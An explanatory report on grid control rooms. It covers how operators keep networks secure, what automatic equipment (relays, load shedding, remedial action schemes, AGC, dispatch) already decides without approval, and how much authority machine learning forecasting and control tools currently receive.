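# How much autonomy grid operators grant machine learning controllers, and why

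## What does a grid control room do, and what would it mean to give a learned controller authority?

An electricity grid carries power from generators to customers through lines, transformers and substations. It stores almost none of that power, so grid operators, the organisations that run transmission and distribution networks, must keep the network in balance at every moment. They direct their networks from control rooms, where a few people work in shifts day and night. These control room operators, called dispatchers in some countries, monitor the network and issue instructions. They have used simple automatic equipment for decades. Machine learning tools are more recent, and grid operators now have to decide how much such a tool may do without a person's approval.

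### What has to stay in balance, and who looks after it

Frequency is the same across a whole interconnected system, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when customers draw more power than generators supply and rises when they draw less. Voltage varies by location, and each substation has its own permitted band. Voltage below the band can lead to a spreading collapse of supply, and voltage above it damages equipment.

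Line loading is the third concern. Current heats a conductor, the metal expands, and the line sags towards whatever is beneath it, so every line has a thermal limit. A line can briefly carry a current that it could not carry all day, as Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. Their team includes staff of the French grid operator RTE and of TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission network and a large part of the German one. When flows exceed a thermal, voltage or stability limit, grid operators call this congestion.

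Transmission operators run the high-voltage lines that cross a country, and distribution operators run the lower-voltage networks that reach streets and factories. Market operators hold the auctions that determine which power stations run. One organisation may combine these roles. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, runs the wholesale market and directs the transmission network but owns no lines, whereas European transmission operators typically own their lines and leave much of the trading to separate power exchanges. The boundary between transmission and distribution used to be simple because power flowed one way across it. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes how solar panels, batteries and other small resources have made distribution networks active parts of the power system. These networks now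 have congestion of their own, and the transmission and distribution control rooms have to coordinate more.

### A shift in the control room

The purpose of a grid control room has hardly changed since the first power networks. The Global Power System Transformation Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future* describes that purpose as keeping supply reliable while withstanding disturbances, and predicts that it will stay the same whatever tasks the room takes on.

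Control room operators once forecast demand by hand, told each power station what to produce, and reconnected every line that tripped. Automatic generation control, automatic reclosing of lines and remedial action schemes (preprogrammed equipment that detects a defined event and acts at once) now do much of that work. According to Marot and colleagues, people in most control rooms still study the network before a planned outage, carry out the switching for it, and step in when equipment fails unexpectedly. They also write reports and manage field crews. Some of this work is still very manual. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) lists giving directions for a switching action by telephone among the routine acts of a TenneT control room operator.

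Wind and solar power have made the job busier. Svensson, in a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology based on interviews and questionnaires, finds that a more volatile system has shifted the work from monitoring to action. In a later questionnaire study by Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Nordic respondents also reported more active balancing work. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability. Only 15 people answered, so the results are just a hint about operators' attitudes.

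The control room works through its energy management system, or EMS, the software that collects measurements, estimates the state of the network and sends commands. The estimating is necessary because the measurements are incomplete, slightly wrong and sometimes contradictory. The software looks for the set of voltages *x*, one magnitude and one angle for each node of the network, that best fits everything the meters report. In the standard method it minimises

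J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that the meter would show if the voltages were *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters thus count for more than poor ones, and a reading that fits badly with all the others stands out as suspect. Once the voltages are known, the flow on every line follows from them.

Every later check depends on this estimate. The most important is the check for N-1 security, the requirement that the network stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. The EMS removes each line, transformer and generator from its model in turn, recalculates the flows and lists the outages that would breach a limit.

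### One line at 80%

Suppose that lines A and B carry power from a windy region in the north to a city in the south. Line A has a limit of 500 megawatts and carries 400, or 80%. Line B carries 300. If B trips, its power spreads over the remaining routes in proportions that depend on their electrical properties. Say that half of it moves to A:

flow on A after the trip = 400 + 0.5 × 300 = 550 megawatts, or 110% of the limit.

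Nothing is overloaded yet, but the network is no longer N-1 secure. The person on shift has several ways to respond.

- **Redispatch** means paying generators to change their output in order to relieve a line. The control room operator asks a northern wind farm to produce less and a southern gas plant to produce more. If each megawatt moved in this way takes half a megawatt off line A once B has gone, removing the excess 50 megawatts requires a shift of 100. At a price difference of €60 per megawatt-hour that costs €6,000 an hour.
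- A **topology action** changes how lines and substation busbars (the heavy conductors at which lines meet) are connected, and so redirects the flows. Opening the coupler between two busbars might push some of the power onto a third route. This costs almost nothing, but it alters the loading of other lines, and the new layout has to pass the N-1 check as well.
- Batteries can absorb power in the north and release it in the south. Limiting customers' consumption also works, and is the unpopular end of the list.
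- The control room operator can prepare a plan and wait. Line B will probably not trip.

Operators can acceptably wait until a line trips before acting if the remedy is fast enough. Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive actions, planned in advance, from remedial actions, taken in real time. They give each decision a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose line B trips and pushes line A to 110%, which A can carry for 20 minutes before automatic equipment disconnects it. If the generators need 15 minutes to respond, the operator has five minutes to decide. If they need 25 minutes, the operator has to act before B trips.

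Engineers find a good action largely through experience and simulation, according to Mussi and colleagues. They think of a remedy, run it through a simulator, look at the result and try another. This works tolerably for redispatch, but topology actions are harder because there are so many. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) counted them in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* for a corner of TenneT's 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands, allowing changes at just seven substations. There are about 200 valid layouts if one substation is reconfigured, about 15,000 if two are, and about 600,000 if three are. At one second per calculation, checking all 600,000 for a single moment of the day would take about a week. With so many options, a machine could find remedies that a person would miss.

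### What counts as a learned controller

A learned controller chooses control actions using a rule fitted to data or simulation rather than written by an engineer. The equipment that disconnects an overloaded line is automatic but not learned, because an engineer wrote its rule.

Developers usually train a learned grid controller with reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. The *state* is the condition of the network, which the controller sees through observations such as line flows, breaker positions and forecasts. An *action* is something the controller can do, such as reconfigure one substation. After each action the simulator moves forward a step and returns a *reward*, perhaps a positive number while all lines stay within limits and a large negative one for an overload. The *policy* is the rule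 that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy over many simulated days to raise the expected sum of rewards, rather than just the next reward, because a switching action that helps now may rule out a better one at the evening peak.

The Dutch example shows the difference that makes. Viebahn and colleagues first tried a "greedy" controller, which at each time step evaluated all of the roughly 200 possible single-substation changes and chose the best one for that moment. It reduced the overloads in a simulated near-future day but did not remove them. A simple reinforcement learning controller removed them by reconfiguring two or three substations. The test covered one day on one small part of a grid, so it does little more than illustrate the idea.

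Several other kinds of control room software are also called AI. A forecasting model learns from data too, but it predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind output, and does not choose an action. Its predictions may still affect how the grid is run, since automatic dispatch relies on such forecasts. An optimiser searches for the best action under objectives and constraints that an engineer wrote down, and it starts a new search for each situation. A trained policy, by contrast, answers quickly because it did most of its searching beforehand. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which proposes remedies for congestion up to 24 hours ahead, is mostly an optimiser. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's method as a search for a varied set of plans that make different trade-offs.

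NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, considers language models as assistants for work that starts with an alarm and proceeds through a study to redispatch and an instruction. A model that drafts the instruction is an adviser, but it would become a learned controller if someone connected its output to the switches.

### Five levels of authority

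A system's authority level is how much it may do before a person has to act. Five levels cover the arrangements found in grid control, and line A can serve as the example for all of them.

| Authority level | What the system does about line A | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows that the loss of B would load A to 110% at 17:00 | Works out a remedy and carries it out |
| Recommends | Lists two topology actions and a redispatch, with their effects | Chooses one, or none, and issues the instructions |
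| Acts on approval | Prepares the switching commands and sends them after a confirmation | Confirms or rejects |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces that it will open a busbar coupler in ten minutes, then does so | Cancels if something looks wrong |
| Acts alone within limits | Opens and closes couplers at three named substations whenever the N-1 check fails | Sets the limits and reads the log |

The biggest difference between levels of authority is between acting on approval and acting unless vetoed. When the controller can only recommend or needs approval, nothing happens to the grid unless a person acts, whereas under a veto or full delegation the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. Engineers call the latter arrangements closed loop, meaning that the controller's commands reach equipment without a person passing them on. The difference between recommending and acting on approval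 is smaller. An operator who takes a recommendation and then telephones a substation goes through the steps again, and may notice that a crew is working on one of the breakers. An operator who approves the action by pressing a button has less chance to notice such a problem.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, uses fewer levels. Its November 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations lists three modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control. Decision support corresponds to informing and recommending, and active control covers the two closed-loop levels. Co-pilot is closest to acting on approval, although the term could also include recommending or closed-loop control.

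Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe three modes for critical infrastructure, though these don't correspond exactly to NERC's. In "AI-assisted full human control", the machine may gather information and suggest decisions, but people carry them out. In "joint human-AI decision-making", both can observe, decide and act, which requires each to track what the other is doing. In "full AI-based control", a person directs a set of autonomous functions and can return to finer manual control when something fails. They place GridOptions in the first mode and argue that grid operators can explore the others only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. Some of them work at TenneT and RTE, so this is close to a statement of the order in which specialists at two large grid operators think the modes should be tried.

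Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ladder of this kind in 1978, with ten levels running from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then separated the kinds of work to automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Many control rooms automate much of the analysis but none of the action. For example, the N-1 check runs by itself, and a person decides what to do about the result.

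Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the ladders because on a single scale more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) sets out Shneiderman's alternative, a two-dimensional framework in which a design can score high on both. The objection has some force for grids, where an automatic voltage regulator that holds whatever value the control room sets arguably gives people more control of voltage than they would have by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people working with automation, raise a different objection. They agree with their colleague Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and so may predict that behavior wrongly. A level of automation therefore records what a grid operator permits, but is a poor guide to how carefully the person on shift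 will examine each proposal.

### Which equipment, how large a change, how much time

The level of automation alone shows little about how much authority a grid operator has handed over. A controller that acts alone on one transformer, moving the voltage a single step at a time, has less power over the network than a program that needs approval but may reconfigure any substation in the country. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a study of systems that combine people, software and machinery, defines each level of automation by the set of actions open to the machine. This definition is useful for grids because it accounts for scope, but one also needs to know whether a person has to confirm the actions.

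The size of the permitted change matters for the same reason. In the example, a controller allowed to shift 10 megawatts of generation could do little harm, but it also couldn't solve the problem, which requires shifting 100. Marot and colleagues imagine a layered "autopilot" along these lines. Control room operators would set targets for the whole network. Regional controllers, each covering several substations, would act around those targets or within a set range. Protection equipment in each substation would enforce the physical limits regardless of what the layers above it did.

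A controller's autonomy also depends on how long a person has to step in. A ten-minute veto window leaves time to run a simulation, but nobody can assess a topology action in five seconds, so a system with a window that short effectively acts alone. Undoing a mistake takes time too. Mussi and colleagues mention that some equipment needs a cooldown period before it can switch again.

In two sessions in TenneT's control room, Koster and colleagues asked operators to think aloud, and found that their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how far they could rely on the forecast. A day ahead, operators have time to weigh every proposal, but the forecasts diverge and it is too early to commit to a plan. Close to real time, the problem is clear but there are only minutes to act. Waiting for human approval is therefore a bigger drawback close to real time, when a fast answer is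 most useful, than a day ahead, when events are more likely to overtake the machine's proposal. Marot and colleagues accept that a grid operator might leave out the confirmation where the response has to be fast, possibly in some emergencies, and where an automated process keeps producing the expected outcome. They would keep a person in the loop for non-trivial decisions. Choosing among 600,000 possible remedies for a congested line in five minutes is both urgent and among the least trivial decisions a control room makes.

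## Which decisions do grid operators already leave to automatic equipment?

Grid operators already leave many of their most urgent decisions to automatic equipment. It disconnects faulty lines, cuts off customers when frequency collapses and adjusts power stations every few seconds, without anyone approving each action. None of this equipment uses machine learning. The fastest devices act within milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene. The slowest is the software that dispatches power stations, which produces new solutions about every five minutes, and a person may still make the final decision.

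### Protective relays

A short circuit, for instance where a tree touches a line, can draw many times the line's normal current. That current can wreck equipment within seconds and throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the system even sooner. A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens the circuit breakers around a piece of equipment when the readings indicate a fault. The relay and breakers usually take about a tenth of a second to do this, before anyone in the control room would notice the fault.

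One common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current. The result, in ohms, shows roughly how far away a fault is, because a longer stretch of line impedes the current more. Suppose a line measures 40 ohms and an engineer sets the relay to trip at once below 32. In normal service the ratio might be 200 ohms, so the relay does not trip. A short circuit halfway along the line lowers the ratio to about 20, and the relay trips the breakers. The engineer leaves out the last fifth of the line because a small measurement error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. A second setting, with a delay of perhaps a third of a second, covers that last fifth.

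People control relays in advance, through their settings. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves New Relay Standard* reports that a mandatory NERC standard governs those settings in North America on lines of 200 kilovolts and above. (FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, is the US regulator that approves NERC's standards.) A control room operator can put a line back into service after a relay disconnects it, but has no chance to veto the disconnection.

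Relays sometimes misoperate, and NERC tracks how often this happens in each region. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by all protection system operations, expressed as a percentage. WECC, the reliability body for western North America, counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the Midwest Reliability Organization brought its rate down to nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years.

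An error rate of about one in 20 seems high for equipment that acts alone, partly because the calculation leaves out all the hours in which relays correctly did nothing. *NERC MISOPS*, an investigation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the most common error by far is an unnecessary trip. Such a trip often removes a single line, which an N-1 secure network can keep running without, but misoperations have also made most cascading blackouts worse.

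### Under-frequency load shedding

When a large power station trips, the spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall in frequency. Their governors then raise output within seconds. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares a governor to the cruise control in a car. Governors can stop the fall, but they don't return frequency to normal.

If the governors can't stop the fall in frequency, under-frequency load shedding cuts off customers. Relays disconnect predefined blocks of demand within seconds, or fractions of a second, after frequency falls to a set value. Suppose a region loses its connection to its neighbours and with it a tenth of its supply. Its relays disconnect 7% of demand at 59.3 hertz and another 7% at 59.1. The first stage leaves the region 3% short, so frequency keeps falling, though more slowly. The second leaves a 4% surplus,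 which the governors can correct by lowering output.

Cutting off customers is among the most drastic things a grid operator can do, yet grid operators leave it entirely to automatic equipment. If frequency fell by half a hertz per second, for example, it would drop from 60 to 59.3 hertz in 1.4 seconds. Engineers choose the thresholds and the blocks of customers in advance, and the control room decides when to reconnect them. So serious consequences alone don't lead grid operators to require human approval. They accept that equipment will sometimes disconnect people without it when waiting would probably mean losing power across the whole region.

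### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme protects the network from the consequences of losing a piece of equipment, while a relay protects the equipment itself. NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, gives the example of power stations that supply a city over two lines. Neither line can carry the full output alone, so a scheme monitors both and cuts generation if either trips.

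A scheme like this could also work for lines A and B. The moment B tripped, it would disconnect 100 megawatts of northern wind power, and southern plants would make up the difference. The grid operator would no longer have to pay for redispatch every windy afternoon to guard against an unlikely outage. NERC acknowledges that owners install some schemes for economic advantage, as well as to fix reliability problems.

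The other reason to leave decisions to automatic equipment is speed. PNNL's *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a 2011 blackout in the American Southwest that affected about 2.7 million customers and unfolded in 11 minutes, too fast for control room operators to stop. According to PNNL, operators in an emergency had to search a notebook or spreadsheet for the prepared scenario closest to what was happening. A remedial action scheme doesn't need that search, because its scenario and response are already programmed.

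#### How a scheme gets approval

A remedial action scheme that acts at the wrong moment can itself cause a blackout. FERC called several of NERC's early standards for these schemes "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable, according to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. NERC's board adopted the current version, PRC-012-2, in 2016, and FERC approved it in *Order No. 837* (2017).

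Before a new scheme goes into service, its owner must send the design to the reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The owner describes the events that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes and the technical studies behind it, including the years and network conditions they covered. The reliability coordinator has four months to review the design unless the two sides agree on another schedule. It checks, among other things, whether the scheme could interfere with other schemes or with protection equipment. The owner must resolve every reliability issue before the scheme starts operating. NERC chose the reliability coordinator as the reviewer because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme.

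The owner also has to show what happens if a component fails. If a faulty sensor, for example, sets off the scheme when no line has tripped, the grid must stay stable, with no cascading outages and with line loadings and voltages within their limits. If a component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event the scheme is designed to handle.

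To pass these tests, engineers can duplicate components so that one failure doesn't disable the scheme, or require several detectors to agree before it acts. They can also prepare to disconnect more than necessary. A scheme that needs to shed 100 megawatts might arm three blocks of 50, so that it still sheds enough if one block fails to disconnect. The engineers must then check that shedding all 150 would do no harm. Some schemes are exempt from both tests because the reliability coordinator has found that neither a false operation nor a failure to operate could contribute to instability or a cascade.

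#### Reviews after approval

A planning coordinator, the organisation that studies the future network, must re-evaluate each approved scheme at least once every five years because the grid changes around it. For example, demand may grow on a circuit that the scheme disconnects, until disconnecting it by mistake would cut off too much demand. Texas RE (2025), the regional reliability body for Texas, listed 1 January 2026 as the deadline for the first of these evaluations.

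Owners must also test each scheme at least every six years, or every twelve for those in the exempt group. A real operation can count as the test. Each time a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had side effects. If the analysis shows a deficiency, the owner has another six months to submit a plan to correct it.

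Under NERC's standard, an owner needs a new review to change the events a scheme monitors, the actions it takes or its logic, except to correct an existing error. Changing a setting, such as lowering the flow at which the scheme arms itself from 500 megawatts to 450, doesn't require one. If a learned controller fell under this standard, retraining it would probably count as a change of logic, and each new version could wait months for approval.

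Control room operators arm some schemes by hand and let an automatic rule arm others. They can take a faulty scheme out of service and run the network more cautiously until someone repairs it. Once the triggering event happens, though, the scheme usually finishes before anyone could step in.

### Automatic generation control

Automatic generation control (AGC) is a program in the EMS that adjusts the output of power stations to bring frequency back to normal and keep exchanges with neighbouring areas on schedule. PJM, which operates the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, runs AGC every two seconds, according to its manual on balancing operations (PJM, 2026).

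Each time, it calculates the area control error, or ACE, which measures how far the area is from meeting its obligations to the wider system. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock errors,

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B(actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the net flow to neighbouring areas, with exports counted as positive. *B* is the frequency bias, the area's agreed share of support for the common frequency. It is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. A negative ACE means the area is generating too little.

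Suppose an area is scheduled to export 500 megawatts but is exporting 520. Its bias is −100 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60.

Interchange term: 520 − 500 = 20 megawatts

Frequency term: 10 × (−100) × (59.98 − 60) = 20 megawatts

ACE = 20 − 20 = 0

The area is exporting an extra 20 megawatts because the whole system is short of power and the area is required to provide that much support. Its governors are already providing it, so AGC should not change the generators' output. A program that used only the interchange would cut output by 20 megawatts and remove the support. If exports were exactly 500 megawatts, the ACE would be −20 megawatts, and AGC would raise output even though the area was keeping to its schedule.

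The formula can also call for the opposite of what a person would do by instinct. In an example from NERC, frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 hertz, and an area with a bias of −50 is importing 310 megawatts instead of the 300 it has bought. The ACE is −5, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more, whereas someone watching only the frequency would turn the generators down.

PJM smooths the ACE into a regulation signal and sends it to power plant owners who have agreed to provide regulation, and they pass it on to their plants. Each plant has an assigned amount of regulation, so the signal can change only a limited part of the system's generation.

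Grid operators automated this task partly because the corrections are small, frequent and easy to reverse, and a formula can specify them completely. Speed alone doesn't explain the automation, since NERC puts the time frame for such control at one to ten minutes, and people once did the work by hand. NERC's *Automatic Generation Control* (2005) required grid operators to run AGC continuously unless doing so harmed reliability, and to adjust generation manually if AGC failed.

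NERC's newer *Balancing Authority Control* focuses on data quality. Grid operators must design their systems to collect the measurements used to calculate area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds. The system that calculates ACE must be available 99.5% of the year, which allows about 44 hours of downtime. Control room operators must be able to see when data are missing or invalid. If a grid operator can't calculate its ACE for more than 30 minutes, it must notify the reliability coordinator.

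It is not uncommon for AGC to stop by itself when a measurement fails or has an implausible value, and staff then dispatch generation by hand until they have fixed the problem, according to Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*. They draw on decades of control room experience, and they list the ability to take manual control among the attributes any new tool needs before staff will accept it.

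PJM's dispatchers can adjust automatic generation control (AGC) while it is running. They can replace a faulty frequency source, add a manual adjustment to the area control error (ACE), or switch to a mode that responds only to frequency if the area becomes isolated from its neighbours. When generation is severely short, a dispatcher calls on power stations to release their reserves. PJM has 15 minutes after a major disturbance to return the ACE to zero or to its earlier level, so a person has time to act.

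### Automatic voltage control

Voltage control is mostly local. A generator's voltage regulator responds almost at once, while a transformer that can change its ratio works in steps. Suppose a transformer controller has a target of 110 kilovolts and a permitted band from 108.5 to 111.5. If the voltage falls to 108 and stays there for a minute, the controller moves the transformer one step, which raises the voltage by about 1.4 kilovolts, and then waits again. The delay keeps it from reacting to every brief dip and wearing out the switch.

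A control room operator has time to change the target, take over manually or block further steps. Blocking is useful when the transmission network is running out of voltage support, because restoring customers' voltage also restores their demand and can deepen the shortage. Grid operators automate transformer adjustments anyway because they may have hundreds of transformers, each needing several small adjustments a day.

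Some grid operators also use central software to set voltage targets for many generators and substations together. This is harder because an adjustment in one place affects voltages elsewhere. Cassiadoro and colleagues described automatic coordination between transmission and distribution voltage equipment as something still to be developed. Engineers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu chose voltage control as the task for a learned controller.

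### Market dispatch software

AGC corrects small imbalances, but most changes in generation follow from economic dispatch, which calculates how much each power station should produce. PJM runs its dispatch program automatically every five minutes. The program uses the state of the network, the demand forecast, generators' offer prices and the limits of their plants to search for the cheapest combination that meets demand and keeps flows within their limits.

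The program produces several solutions, and PJM's dispatchers choose the one they consider best. PJM then sends the resulting output targets to plant owners, who physically control the generators. On the scale of authority levels, the program is close to acting on approval.

Dispatchers can also correct the program's inputs. If demand is running 400 megawatts above the forecast, a dispatcher can enter a bias of 400, and the program will dispatch for the higher figure. PJM uses the same method for errors in wind and solar forecasts, generators that don't perform as expected, and lost data. The program spreads the bias over PJM's whole territory, so dispatchers can't use it to correct a forecast error in just one city.

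A dispatch mistake could be larger than a mistake by the faster controls. A transformer controller adjusts one transformer by one step, while a bad dispatch solution could send the wrong targets to power stations across 13 states. Dispatch also leaves enough time for a person to look at the solution.

### What these devices share

| Equipment | Trigger | Extent of the action | How engineers check it |
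|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Electrical readings cross a setting | Opens the breakers around a piece of equipment | Calculations for faults at different places |
| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency falls to a set value | Disconnects a predefined block of customers | Simulations of large losses of supply |
| Remedial action scheme | A specified event, such as the loss of a line | Disconnects named generators or customers, or reconfigures named lines | Studies of each event and of single component failures |
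| Automatic generation control | ACE moves away from zero | Adjusts participating plants within their assigned amounts | Continuous measurement against NERC's limits |
| Automatic voltage control | Voltage stays outside its band | Moves a transformer one step or adjusts a generator within its limits | Simulations at high and low demand |
| Market dispatch software | The clock, or a dispatcher's request | Sets new targets for power stations across the market | Network limits built into each solution, then a dispatcher's choice |

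Apart from dispatch, each device has a written rule, a defined trigger and an action of known size, which makes testing manageable. A remedial action scheme for two lines has to handle the loss of either line and the failure of each of its own components, and engineers can study all of those cases before the scheme goes into service. They can also work out the worst result of a false operation, because they know everything the scheme can disconnect. After an event, they can compare the action with the written rule. Without that rule, the scheme's owner would struggle to establish within 120 days whether the right conditions had triggered it.

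Dispatch software also has a written objective, but it has too many possible solutions for engineers to study each one. Instead, they build the network limits into the calculation, and at PJM a dispatcher reviews the solution before it goes to the power stations.

Engineers design the fixed rules in emergency controls for the conditions they expect. PNNL points out that when the grid is in a different state, these controls tend to be either overly cautious or not very effective. Adding more cases to the rules helps only until there are too many to study.

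## What do machine learning tools decide or advise in control rooms today?

Machine learning came into control rooms mainly through forecasting, and most of its uses there still stop short of issuing commands. Learned models predict demand, wind output and the charge left in batteries. Language models have begun to screen requests to take equipment out of service. Few tools recommend specific switching actions, and one that does, TenneT's GridOptions, finds them by search rather than learning.

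### What respondents told NERC

NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations includes a survey with 47 responses, which scored a list of uses from 0 to 5. Load forecasting had the highest mean, 2.83, and generating switching orders had the lowest, 1.08. A switching order is the sequence of steps for taking equipment out of service or returning it, such as opening a breaker, then the disconnectors on either side, then earthing the line. A mistake in the sequence can black out a substation or kill a field crew member. A load forecast that is 2% too low usually costs money, and the control room can correct for it as the hour approaches.

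The sample of 47 is small. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States alone. If individual scores typically lay 1.5 points from the mean, the sampling error on each mean would be about 1.5/√47, or 0.2 points. The gap between forecasting and switching orders is far larger than that, but the ranking of two uses with similar scores could easily be due to chance. People who answer a survey about machine learning may also be more interested in it than their colleagues. A mean is also a poor guide to any one control room, since 27 scores of 5 and 20 of 0 would average 2.87.

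In the same survey, 53% of the 47 people who answered said they would know when a tool was wrong, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. This measures their confidence rather than their skill, and the confidence is more plausible for some tools than for others. A bad load forecast shows up within hours, when meter readings show how much electricity customers used. A topology recommendation that was safe but worse than another option may never be noticed, because nobody can rerun the day with the other option to compare the results.

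Newer surveys give similar results on forecasting. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it to monitor equipment or predict when it will need maintenance. These figures count companies that have such a tool anywhere in the business, so they don't show how many control rooms depend on one.

### How a forecast affects the grid without issuing a command

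On the scale of authority levels, a forecast only informs. Its influence comes from the programs and people that use the number.

Suppose a grid operator expects demand of 10,000 megawatts at six in the evening and a learned model predicts 3,000 megawatts of wind. Other plants must supply the remaining 7,000. Some need eight hours to start, so the scheduling software decides in the morning which ones to run. If the wind turns out to be only 2,400 megawatts, the grid is 600 megawatts short and it is too late to start the slow plants. The control room operator has to use reserves, imports or fast, expensive gas turbines. The forecast in effect left a particular plant switched off, although no one considered an instruction to do so.

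People have more chance to intervene close to real time. PJM blends several load forecasts, and its operators can adjust the result. As with the bias that dispatchers can enter into the five-minute dispatch program, somebody has to notice a problem before correcting it. If nobody does, the program uses the forecast as it stands, so a forecast that feeds dispatch looks more like a tool that acts unless vetoed than one that acts only on approval. PJM's dispatchers can still catch an error later, when they choose among the resulting solutions, although every solution may rest on the same wrong forecast.

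#### Sizing reserves

Forecasts also affect how much spare capacity a grid operator holds. Reserves cover forecast errors and the sudden loss of power stations, and a common way to size them is to accept a small, fixed risk of running out. In symbols, the grid operator looks for the smallest reserve *R* that satisfies

P(shortfall > R | conditions) ≤ 1%

The learned part of the tool estimates how large the shortfall might be under the conditions expected tomorrow. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts on a calm day, the 1% rule requires 2.33 × 100, or 233 megawatts of reserve. If the standard deviation is 300 megawatts on a day when a storm front might arrive early or late, the rule requires 699. A grid operator that held 500 megawatts every day would pay for 267 it didn't need on the calm day and run a risk of nearly 5% instead of 1% on the stormy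 day.

ERCOT calculates its needs for reserves and similar services once a year. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that setting them annually helps the companies that supply customers hedge their costs, but can underestimate what the system needs at times. It lists a machine learning forecast of those needs as a possible future use. Elia, the Belgian transmission operator, has recalculated its reserve needs every day since 2020, using a method that includes machine learning. The national regulator approved that method in advance.

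Approving the method makes more sense than approving each day's figure. A control room operator who sees 699 megawatts on a screen has no independent way to tell whether 650 would have been enough. A single day's outcome is little help, because a reserve that is too small still suffices on most days. Checking the method takes many months of data, over which shortfalls should exceed the reserve about 1% of the time.

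### What ERCOT runs and what it is considering

ERCOT's paper distinguishes the machine learning tools ERCOT already uses from those it might adopt. It describes two forecasting tools in use. One predicts the state of charge of batteries, for the whole system and for each battery. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are customers that can cut their demand quickly.

The state of charge matters because a battery's power rating doesn't show how long it can supply power. A 100-megawatt battery with 50 megawatt-hours left can run at full output for only half an hour, so a control room operator can't count on all 100 megawatts throughout a two-hour evening shortage.

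Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The tool averages the predictions of seven models, so that their individual errors partly cancel. A different kind of model, a neural network designed for sequences, supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff across ERCOT can view the results in a web tool to analyse problems in the market. ERCOT describes no direct connection between the results and dispatch, so they only inform staff.

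A third tool looks for anomalies in market prices. ERCOT lists it among the techniques it has already deployed, but also describes it as still in development. Most price anomalies turned out to come from faulty input data in the real-time dispatch program. The tool combines statistical tests with learned models to find the cause sooner. ERCOT has been looking for anomalies with fixed rules, which is slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. If faulty data can pass through dispatch unnoticed for that long, the 53% who expect to recognise a tool's mistakes may be too optimistic.

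ERCOT's list of possible uses is much longer. It includes predicting forced outages, warning the control room when the weather makes large forecast errors likely, and finding the origin of oscillations in the grid. In a use closer to control, machine learning might speed up the calculation that finds the cheapest secure way to run the network. That calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to limit how much it studies in real time. Language models might eventually recommend emergency actions such as disconnecting customers. ERCOT rates the benefits and effort of these ideas only provisionally.

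ERCOT faces several practical obstacles to using machine learning before it can consider how much authority to grant it. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across departments. Few of its staff are trained to build machine learning models, because it has hired mainly for power systems experience. NERC's security standards limit its use of cloud computing, and the models need continual retuning because the grid changes quickly. ERCOT also cites trust, saying that adoption has been slow partly because engineers find it hard to see how a model reached its answer.

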